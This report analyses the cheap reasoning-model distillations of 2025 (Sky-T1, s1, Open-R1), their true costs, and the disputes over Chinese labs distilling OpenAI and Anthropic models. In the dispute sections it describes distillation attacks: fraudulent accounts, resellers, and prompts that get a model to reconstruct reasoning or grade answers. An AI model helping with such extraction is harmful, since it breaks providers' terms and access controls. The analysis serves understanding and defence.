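# Cheap reasoning distillation after DeepSeek R1, frontier labs' leads and compute governance

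## Reasoning models, distillation and the cheap replications of early 2025

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The text of those steps is its reasoning trace, which a provider may show, summarise or hide. OpenAI brought such models to wide attention with o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 that December, but did not disclose the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar strength that anyone could download. Around the same time, university groups in the United States trained reasoning models and advertised costs of $450 or less.

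The university groups relied on distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If distillation is both cheap and effective, it threatens the lead of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and weakens policies that govern AI through access to computing power. How serious these threats are depends on what the cheap projects actually did, much of which the headlines left unclear.

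### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Developers start with a base model that someone has already pretrained on a very large body of text. They can turn it into a reasoning model in two ways, and many projects combine both.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions together with complete written responses. They then adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those responses. For a question x and a response of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

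−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigns. This is imitation, so a great deal depends on the examples. It is also cheap, because the text already exists when training starts.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked responses. The model writes its own attempts and a reward marks the good ones. DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 attempts, and a simple program rewards those with the correct final answer (there is a further reward for keeping to the required format). The algorithm then scores each attempt against its siblings:

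advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable, without anyone showing the model how to reason. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore has to get hard problems right at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it.

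Distillation also has an older, narrower sense, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized in 2015. In that version, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens. The formula above would then use a sum over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, in place of the single "right" token. This gives the student more information per token, but it requires those probabilities, which companies selling a closed model rarely release in full. The looser sense, now the usual one, is supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. Anyone who can query a teacher and read its traces can do this, and all the projects below did.

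### What DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any worked examples. The resulting model was called R1-Zero, and its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer as training went on, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over earlier steps. The traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

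For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand tidied traces and then ran reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, including some 600,000 reasoning samples whose answers had passed a check, and finished with more reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%.

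The release on 20 January included R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence, a paper on the method, and six smaller models. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. The one based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. So DeepSeek itself had distilled R1 cheaply before anyone outside the company worked with the model.

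The $5.6 million that newspapers reported as the cost of R1 is the cost of V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek had published in December 2024 and whose base version R1 builds on. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counts 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* puts R1's additional training at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same hourly price. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and making the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total for V3 and R1 is just under $5.9 million, excluding salaries and preparatory experiments such as those DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

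### Sky-T1: 17,000 examples from an open teacher

Sky-T1-32B-Preview predates R1, although people often describe the cheap models as offshoots of R1. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the model's code repository on 9 January 2025, eleven days before R1 came out, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Sky-T1* (2025), an index entry for the project. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model.

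NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025) sets out the recipe. The team collected QwQ's answers to mathematics and coding problems and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the traces in a uniform layout. They discarded every sample with a wrong answer, comparing mathematical results with the known solution and running code against its tests. Before the rewriting, the team's parser, which took the last block of code as the solution, marked only about 25% of QwQ's answers correct on one coding dataset. Afterwards it marked more than 90% correct, because most of the apparent errors had been failures to find the answer in the text.

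The final set contained about 17,000 examples, roughly 10,000 in mathematics, 5,000 in coding, and the rest science questions and puzzles. NovaSky used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model without reasoning training. Three passes through the data took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 152 chip-hours, which would cost about $450 at the list prices of the cloud company Lambda. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% (5 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems), compared with 15 problems solved by QwQ, the teacher model.

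NovaSky also reported that student models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and tended to produce repetitive text. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, trained on some fifty times as many examples, reached 55.5% on AIME 2024, so size was probably not the only obstacle. An early version of Sky-T1 trained on a few thousand mathematics problems had already reached 43.3%. Adding coding examples lowered its score to 36.7%, and adding harder problems of both kinds brought it back up. NovaSky attributed the drop to differences between mathematical and coding reasoning. That may be right, but the drop amounts to two problems on a 30-problem test.

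Two weeks later the team had a version with shorter reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 PhD-level science questions, its average response was 2,148 tokens, down from 3,503, while accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.6% (NovaSky, 2025).

### s1: 1,000 examples from a closed teacher

At the end of January a group from Stanford, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI asked how small the training set could get. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics, and sent all of them to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. This was a closed Google model whose traces they could read through its programming interface. They then cut the pile down by quality, difficulty and diversity:

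- Dropping failed requests and badly formatted items left 51,581 questions.
- They ran two ordinary Qwen models on the questions and removed any that either could solve, which left 24,496.
- They sorted the rest into subject areas, picked an area at random, and drew a question from it with a strong preference for long traces, repeating this until they had 1,000. (A few hundred places had already gone to questions from sources they trusted.)

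Unlike NovaSky, they did not require correct answers, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the final 1,000 solutions as correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and the results suggest that it could do so from flawed examples. The student was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

The team tested the selection by training the same model on other subsets. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on the chosen 1,000 examples, 36.7% with a random 1,000, and 26.7% with a set chosen only for diversity. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. The margins are wide because the test has so few problems. The 95% interval for the difference between the full set and the chosen 1,000 runs from −13 to +20 points, so the test doesn't show which is better. The chosen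 set's advantage over the diversity-only set is clear (10 to 40 points), but its advantage over a set of the longest traces is less certain because that interval reaches down to zero.

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that 1,000 examples had such a large effect because the base model already saw plenty of reasoning during pretraining, and fine-tuning merely activates the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reuses the s1 work, makes the claim more firmly, describing the result as "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights". The evidence is indirect, but it seems unlikely that a model could learn competition mathematics from scratch from 1,000 solutions when nearly half of them are wrong.

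The other half of the paper is budget forcing, a technique used after training to control how long a model reasons. A reasoning model emits a special marker when it is ready to answer. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts that marker early. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues reasoning. In the paper's example, the model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter and counts 2. The software then adds "Wait" instead of letting the reasoning end, and the model rereads the question, counts again and answers 3.

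With up to four such interventions per problem, s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains level off at around six interventions, and a model repeatedly kept from stopping can fall into loops. The choice of word may matter little, since with two interventions the model solved only one more problem using "Wait" than using "Hmm".

A week after the first release, the team released s1.1, which kept the same 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's traces with new ones generated by R1. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also records this change. The team's model card (simplescaling, 2025) shows AIME 2024 unchanged at 56.7%, GPQA Diamond up from 59.6% to 63.6%, and the first of the two 2025 AIME papers up from 26.7% to 60.0%. The questions and training procedure were the same, so the better teacher evidently helped. However, adding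 "Wait" no longer raised the AIME scores for s1.1.

### How close they came to o1-preview

Both groups compared their work with o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model and by then no longer its best. Muennighoff and colleagues put the scores side by side, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting point) | none | 26.7 | 49.0 |
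| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6 | 73.3 |
| o1 | undisclosed | 74.4 | 77.3 |

In mathematics, Sky-T1 roughly equalled o1-preview and s1-32B beat it. The s1 abstract's claim that the model beats o1-preview "by up to 27%" is a relative figure, equivalent to 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems. In science, both models were well behind o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, s1-32B trailed it by about 27 questions out of 198, and Sky-T1 trailed by more. This is plausibly because science questions require knowledge as well as method, and a thousand traces, most of them mathematical, add little knowledge. Neither model matched the full o1 on either test.

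Even the mathematics result should be read with some care. s1-32B scored above o1-preview on AIME 2024, but simplescaling lists it below o1-preview on the first AIME exam of 2025, at 26.7% to 37.5%. That exam has only 15 problems, though they were new.

The baselines also differ between reports. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 16.7% on AIME 2024 in NovaSky's report and 26.7% in the s1 paper, a difference of three problems. Using the higher baseline reduces Sky-T1's gain from 27 points to 17. Prompts, the way the software reads answers, and chance can all produce gaps like this. Muennighoff and colleagues found that changing only the batch size could alter scores, because two runs would match for thousands of tokens, differ in one, and end with different answers. Their paper gives two scores for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, 72.6% and 58.3%. A lead of two or three AIME problems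 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another when their scores come from different reports.

### Open-R1: rebuilding the missing pieces

DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a description, but not the data or the training code. Elie Bakouch, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version of DeepSeek's AI 'reasoning' model* (2025) that replication was difficult without a dataset, experiment details or intermediate models. About a week after R1's release, his team's post *Open-R1* announced a project to fill the gaps. Some readers thought the reproduction was already finished, and one of the post's writers had to explain in the comments that it was only an introduction to the project.

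The project's repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), gives a plan in three steps. The first was to replicate DeepSeek's small distilled models by collecting a good set of traces from R1. The second was to replicate the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably require large new datasets. The third was to turn a base model into a finished reasoning model through several stages of training.

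In February the team released 220,000 mathematical traces from R1, and in March about 100,000 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems. On 26 May it published Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 verified traces in mathematics, coding and science, and a model called OpenR1-Distill-7B. By Hugging Face's measurements, the model scores 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The two models are about level on GPQA Diamond (52.8% against 52.4%), but OpenR1-Distill-7B is behind on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test (89.0% against 93.5%).

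Hugging Face then declared step one complete. The repository contains code for reinforcement learning, but its list of milestones doesn't show step two or step three as complete. So the project, titled a "fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1", reproduced the distilled 7-billion-parameter model but not R1 itself. A well-staffed company finished the distillation in four months and did not report finishing the rest, which suggests that distillation is the easier part.

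### What the advertised prices include

The press reported costs of $6, $20 and $50 for the same model, s1. Each figure covers only the final training run, which used 16 H100 chips for 26 minutes, or about 7 chip-hours. The figures differ because they assume different rental rates. At roughly $3 per chip-hour, the rate behind NovaSky's $450 figure, the run costs about $20. The $6 figure requires a rate below $1, while the $50 figure was an upper limit ("under $50") that allows a rate of about $7. These figures, including NovaSky's, are not necessarily what anyone paid, since the s1 team did part of its work on a Stanford cluster and NovaSky thanks Lambda and another company for computing support.

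The biggest omission from the headline training costs is the base model. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and released it for free, and most of the student models' knowledge comes from that pretraining. The costs also leave out the teacher model, whether Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini or DeepSeek's R1, and unsuccessful experiments, such as NovaSky's smaller students and rejected data mixtures. For s1, the comparison run on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, more than fifty times as many as the publicized run.

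Producing s1's 1,000 examples also took more computation than is obvious from the size of the final set. The team preferred questions with long reasoning traces, which it could identify only after Gemini had written all 59,029 traces. At an average of 3,600 tokens each, these came to over 200 million tokens, and the final set kept fewer than 5 million. Further computation went into running two Qwen models on the questions and having Anthropic's Claude grade their attempts.

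Anyone repeating the work, though, can avoid most of these costs, because the s1 team published its questions, traces and code, and the Qwen weights are free to download. The last step can be repeated on a rented machine for about $20. That is about the right price for copying a reasoning model after others have paid for the base model, the teacher and the data selection, but it is badly misleading as the cost of developing one.

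## OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek and the replies

In the last week of January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The argument has now lasted almost two years, partly because people on both sides run four questions together:

- Did DeepSeek train on text from OpenAI's models?
- Would that have broken OpenAI's terms of use?
- Would it have been unlawful in some other way?
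- Does it explain why R1 was so good?

These questions need separate answers. A company can break a contract without infringing copyright, and it can train on a rival's outputs and still get most of its results from its own methods.

### The claims of January 2025

Alarm about R1 took almost $1 trillion off the value of technology stocks on Monday 27 January. By Wednesday, Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people taking large amounts of data the previous autumn through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets customers' software send requests to the models. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest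 investor, alerted OpenAI, and the two companies blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but did not describe the evidence. OpenAI itself said only that it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", and promised to share more as it learned more. When Nolan (2025) asked for details for *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, OpenAI declined to give any.

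The public evidence at this point was an anonymous report of suspicious traffic, with a tentative attribution. The timing is consistent with distillation, since the traffic came before both V3 and R1. But nobody said publicly which models the accounts had queried, how much text they had taken or how it was used. A provider can see the requests sent to its servers but not a competitor's training set, and Nolan points out that OpenAI would struggle to prove distillation without DeepSeek's internal data.

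### Hidden traces and ChatGPT's text on the web

One early reply was that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them as the s1 team collected Gemini's. This rules out the easiest way of copying o1, but Nolan notes that o1's visible answers were laid out in steps and might have been enough to help train a rival.

A teacher model can also be useful when its reasoning trace is hidden. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attributes two such methods to DeepSeek. One was to give Claude a finished response and ask it to write the reasoning that might have produced it. The other was to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. A reconstructed trace may differ from the teacher's actual reasoning,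 but it could still be useful, since s1 learned from traces that were often wrong.

A second reply concerned V3 sometimes identifying itself as ChatGPT, which had prompted rumours of copying since December 2024. By then the web was full of ChatGPT's answers, and a model trained to predict web text will learn from them, including the phrases in which ChatGPT introduces itself. The behaviour is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's text reached DeepSeek's training data, but poor evidence that DeepSeek put it there on purpose. The web explanation doesn't rule out deliberate copying, because training on ChatGPT's answers on purpose could produce the same behaviour.

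The difference matters for the terms of use because opening an OpenAI account means accepting them, while collecting a web page on which a stranger has pasted a ChatGPT answer involves no agreement with OpenAI.

### What DeepSeek told Nature

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) states that the pretraining data for V3-Base consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek concedes there that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. It says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's synthetic data during the "cooldown", the final stretch of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces this passage but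 doesn't verify it.

The supplement traces the reasoning examples used in the later stages of training to DeepSeek's own models. R1-Zero wrote the first few thousand, and V3 tidied them up. An intermediate version of R1 produced the much larger set used later, with V3 judging answers that a simple rule could not check. The non-reasoning examples covered tasks such as writing and factual questions, and some came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3.

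When the journal's referees asked about OpenAI, DeepSeek told them that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Nature's news report, reprinted in Scientific American as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This clearly denies the most serious version of the charge, but it does not rule out that other OpenAI output went into fine-tuning. DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper, so outsiders cannot check the denial against it.

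Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, said he could not be 100% sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's recipe led him to think it was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review, so that others could check and improve the algorithms.

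### Does reinforcement learning explain R1 without OpenAI?

The published method mostly helps explain R1's performance. In the main paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples, came within two percentage points of the finished R1 on AIME 2024. If this account is accurate, reinforcement learning can produce nearly all of R1's ability in competition mathematics, and stolen traces would explain little of it.

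A sceptic could argue that V3-Base had already learned o1-style reasoning from the web, and that reinforcement learning only brought it out. DeepSeek tested a version of this idea on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, the month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model averaged 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which was not a reasoning model, scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

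That base model's training data can't have included o1 output, so the method doesn't depend on it. The experiment shows the method working at a small scale, but its 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and it doesn't rule out text from older OpenAI models in the training data.

Independent replication is also incomplete. Other groups have had success with reinforcement learning on smaller models, but Hugging Face, Tunstall's employer, had marked only the distillation step of its R1 project as complete. Nobody outside DeepSeek has rerun the whole process from V3-Base and obtained R1. Tunstall's "probably" therefore seems about right. OpenAI's traces look unnecessary for R1, so they are a poor explanation of its performance even if DeepSeek used some.

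### Copyright, contracts and OpenAI's own scraping

Many people found the accusation funny. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* pointed out that OpenAI had built its models on other people's work, largely without permission and sometimes against the terms of the sites it took from. Later in 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to preserve "American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material", in a proposal quoted by TheWrap's *OpenAI Argues US Will Forfeit AI Lead to China*. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but its practical importance is legal, and it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek took the data.

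The article Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025), written by lawyers for the publication Law360, explains why a copyright claim would be difficult:

- The US Copyright Office requires human authorship. In a report of January 2025 it concluded that merely writing a prompt does not make the resulting output copyrightable.
- OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in an output to the user who asked for it. Even if the text were copyrightable, OpenAI probably wouldn't own it.
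- OpenAI has defended its own training on newspaper articles as fair use, an exception to copyright. It would have trouble arguing that DeepSeek's similar conduct is theft.

The lawyers also doubted that OpenAI's other intellectual property claims would succeed. OpenAI is unlikely to hold a patent covering model outputs alone, and it had given no specific evidence that DeepSeek illegally accessed its trade secrets. They considered a contract claim more promising, because OpenAI's terms forbid users to extract data or output automatically. Nolan also reports that using OpenAI's outputs to train a rival reasoning model would breach the terms. If DeepSeek did this deliberately through OpenAI accounts, a breach of contract is fairly easy to establish, though a broader crime of "IP theft" is much harder to establish.

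Coverage of Anthropic's later complaint blurred the same distinction. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional access restrictions. False account details might support other claims, such as fraud, depending on how each account was obtained. US export controls did not cover distillation as of June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

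### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and its American competitors (quoted in Seetharaman and Arámburo). OpenAI said that accounts it linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that concealed where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek's staff had written software to collect outputs. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorized resellers, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026).

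This is much more specific than the January 2025 statement, but it is still OpenAI's description of its own logs. It concerns attempts to obtain outputs, mostly after R1 had come out, and doesn't establish what DeepSeek trained R1 on. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, and a later witness, Mahmood, nevertheless stated as fact what OpenAI had originally called "indications". Moolenaar said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", and two months later Mahmood testified to the committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1.

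Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A letter of 10 June also named Alibaba, according to Reuters (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the requests went through resellers that spread them over many accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought |
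|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning with tools, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic called the Alibaba campaign the largest it knew of. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

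Anthropic says it attributed the first three campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington think tank that takes the threat seriously, warns that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the figures to argue for export controls. However, OpenAI described similar behaviour by DeepSeek, which makes Anthropic's claim about that company more convincing.

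DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the total, but this is a weak defence because 150,000 exchanges could still supply plenty of fine-tuning data. Sky-T1 used 17,000 examples and s1 only 1,000. Some of the requests were for grades, though, so an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. The figure is weak evidence about R1 because it concerns Claude and comes without dates. It makes it more believable that DeepSeek's staff distilled American models at some point, but it can't show that they distilled OpenAI's before January 2025.

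### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the US government made a similar accusation about a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

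Several AI experts objected that the officials had offered no evidence and that a model's output isn't copyrighted anyway (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The copyright objection is a good answer to Helberg's language, but it doesn't settle whether Moonshot used the outputs or broke Anthropic's terms.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", because Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. This is a convincing argument against the idea that K3 was built from Fable 5 from the ground up, but a weaker one against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in a late round of fine-tuning, which can be quick. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Xian's dates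 also don't rule out distillation of older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

Beijing soon countered that American firms train on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

### The dates in the September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the US government's most detailed version of the accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1, and repeats the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable 5.

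The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of them did not exist when R1 came out on 20 January 2025. Ten of the twelve are easy to date:

| Release | Models on the advisory's DeepSeek list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to July 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Grok 4 |
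| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names OpenAI used. The first may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and the second probably means GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the version of R1 that shook the stock market.

The later entries could concern later versions, because DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names. It released a new R1 in mid-2025, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions developers who suspected that version was trained on Gemini. But this doesn't explain the entries for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. Both came out after the updated R1 and after the period the advisory gives, so either the period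 or the list is wrong.

The remaining claim, that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4 or GPT-4o for the original R1, is possible and would fit what Microsoft saw in autumn 2024. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish. But the advisory's passage on DeepSeek has only one footnote, which cites DeepSeek's V3 report for the $5.6 million training cost. Although the advisory mentions "reasoning capabilities", its list of what DeepSeek extracted consists mostly of abilities such as legal tasks, writing, question answering and using software tools, and doesn't include competition mathematics, for which R1 became known.

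The agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, citing the campaigns' size and sophistication. That inference is weak, because the size of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the outputs, not how much they improved its models. SCSP similarly notes that Chinese models catching up with American ones on test scores doesn't prove that distillation caused it.

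China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. The response came shortly before planned talks between the two countries, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

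Anthropic acknowledges that American companies use distillation, but its example is of labs distilling their own models. The American complaint is about using disguised accounts to take outputs from someone else's model, and calling distillation a neutral technique doesn't address that complaint.

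## How far distillation narrows the frontier labs' lead

In early 2025, R1 and its cheap replications convinced many investors and commentators that the frontier labs had no advantage that competitors couldn't cheaply copy. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then. Its shareholders had a slightly different worry, that good models would soon need far fewer chips.

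"Lead" can mean three things here:

- Capability: how much better the leading lab's model is than its competitors' on a given date.
- Time: how many months competitors need to reach the leading lab's current level.
- Commercial advantage: whether customers pay enough extra for the better model to cover the cost of developing it.

A lab's leads in time, capability and customers can move in different directions. If progress speeds up, competitors who stay four months behind fall further behind in capability. A lab can also keep the best model and still lose customers who are happy with the performance of last spring's best models at a much lower price.

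### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek's own distilled models give a fairly direct view of what distillation transfers. The students below all started from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The scores, in per cent, come from *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
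| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Whether a tiny model matches a large one depends heavily on the test. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH-500, the easier mathematics test, but loses almost two-thirds of it on AIME 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, it does only a little better than guessing.

The choice of base model matters as well as its size. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, based on Meta's Llama, scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, no better than the 32-billion-parameter student based on Qwen. Qwen's pretraining may have included more mathematics. R1's students were fine-tuned on only a few billion tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining, so most of the facts and techniques they needed had to come from pretraining.

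DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. Distillation also produced higher scores on GPQA Diamond (62.1% versus 55.0%) and on a coding test (57.2% versus 40.2%).

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar result from much less data. The researchers gave R1 all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the responses. The resulting model beat the best models that other groups had trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning. Past AIME problems are unusually good preparation for AIME 2024, though, so 920 examples might achieve much less in another field.

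Distillation has the advantage for small models because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces occasionally, while a teacher's trace gives the student a solution it might never have produced. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made answers longer and more repetitive with no meaningful gain on AIME problems, though larger models did improve.

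Distillation requires a teacher model that someone has already trained, and reinforcement learning made R1 worth copying. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current level may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### What a student can't get from its teacher

During fine-tuning, the student always continues the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and reinforcement learning trains it to do this. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute for the student's own. The student would hardly ever write most of them, so their rewards provide little evidence about which of its own habits work.

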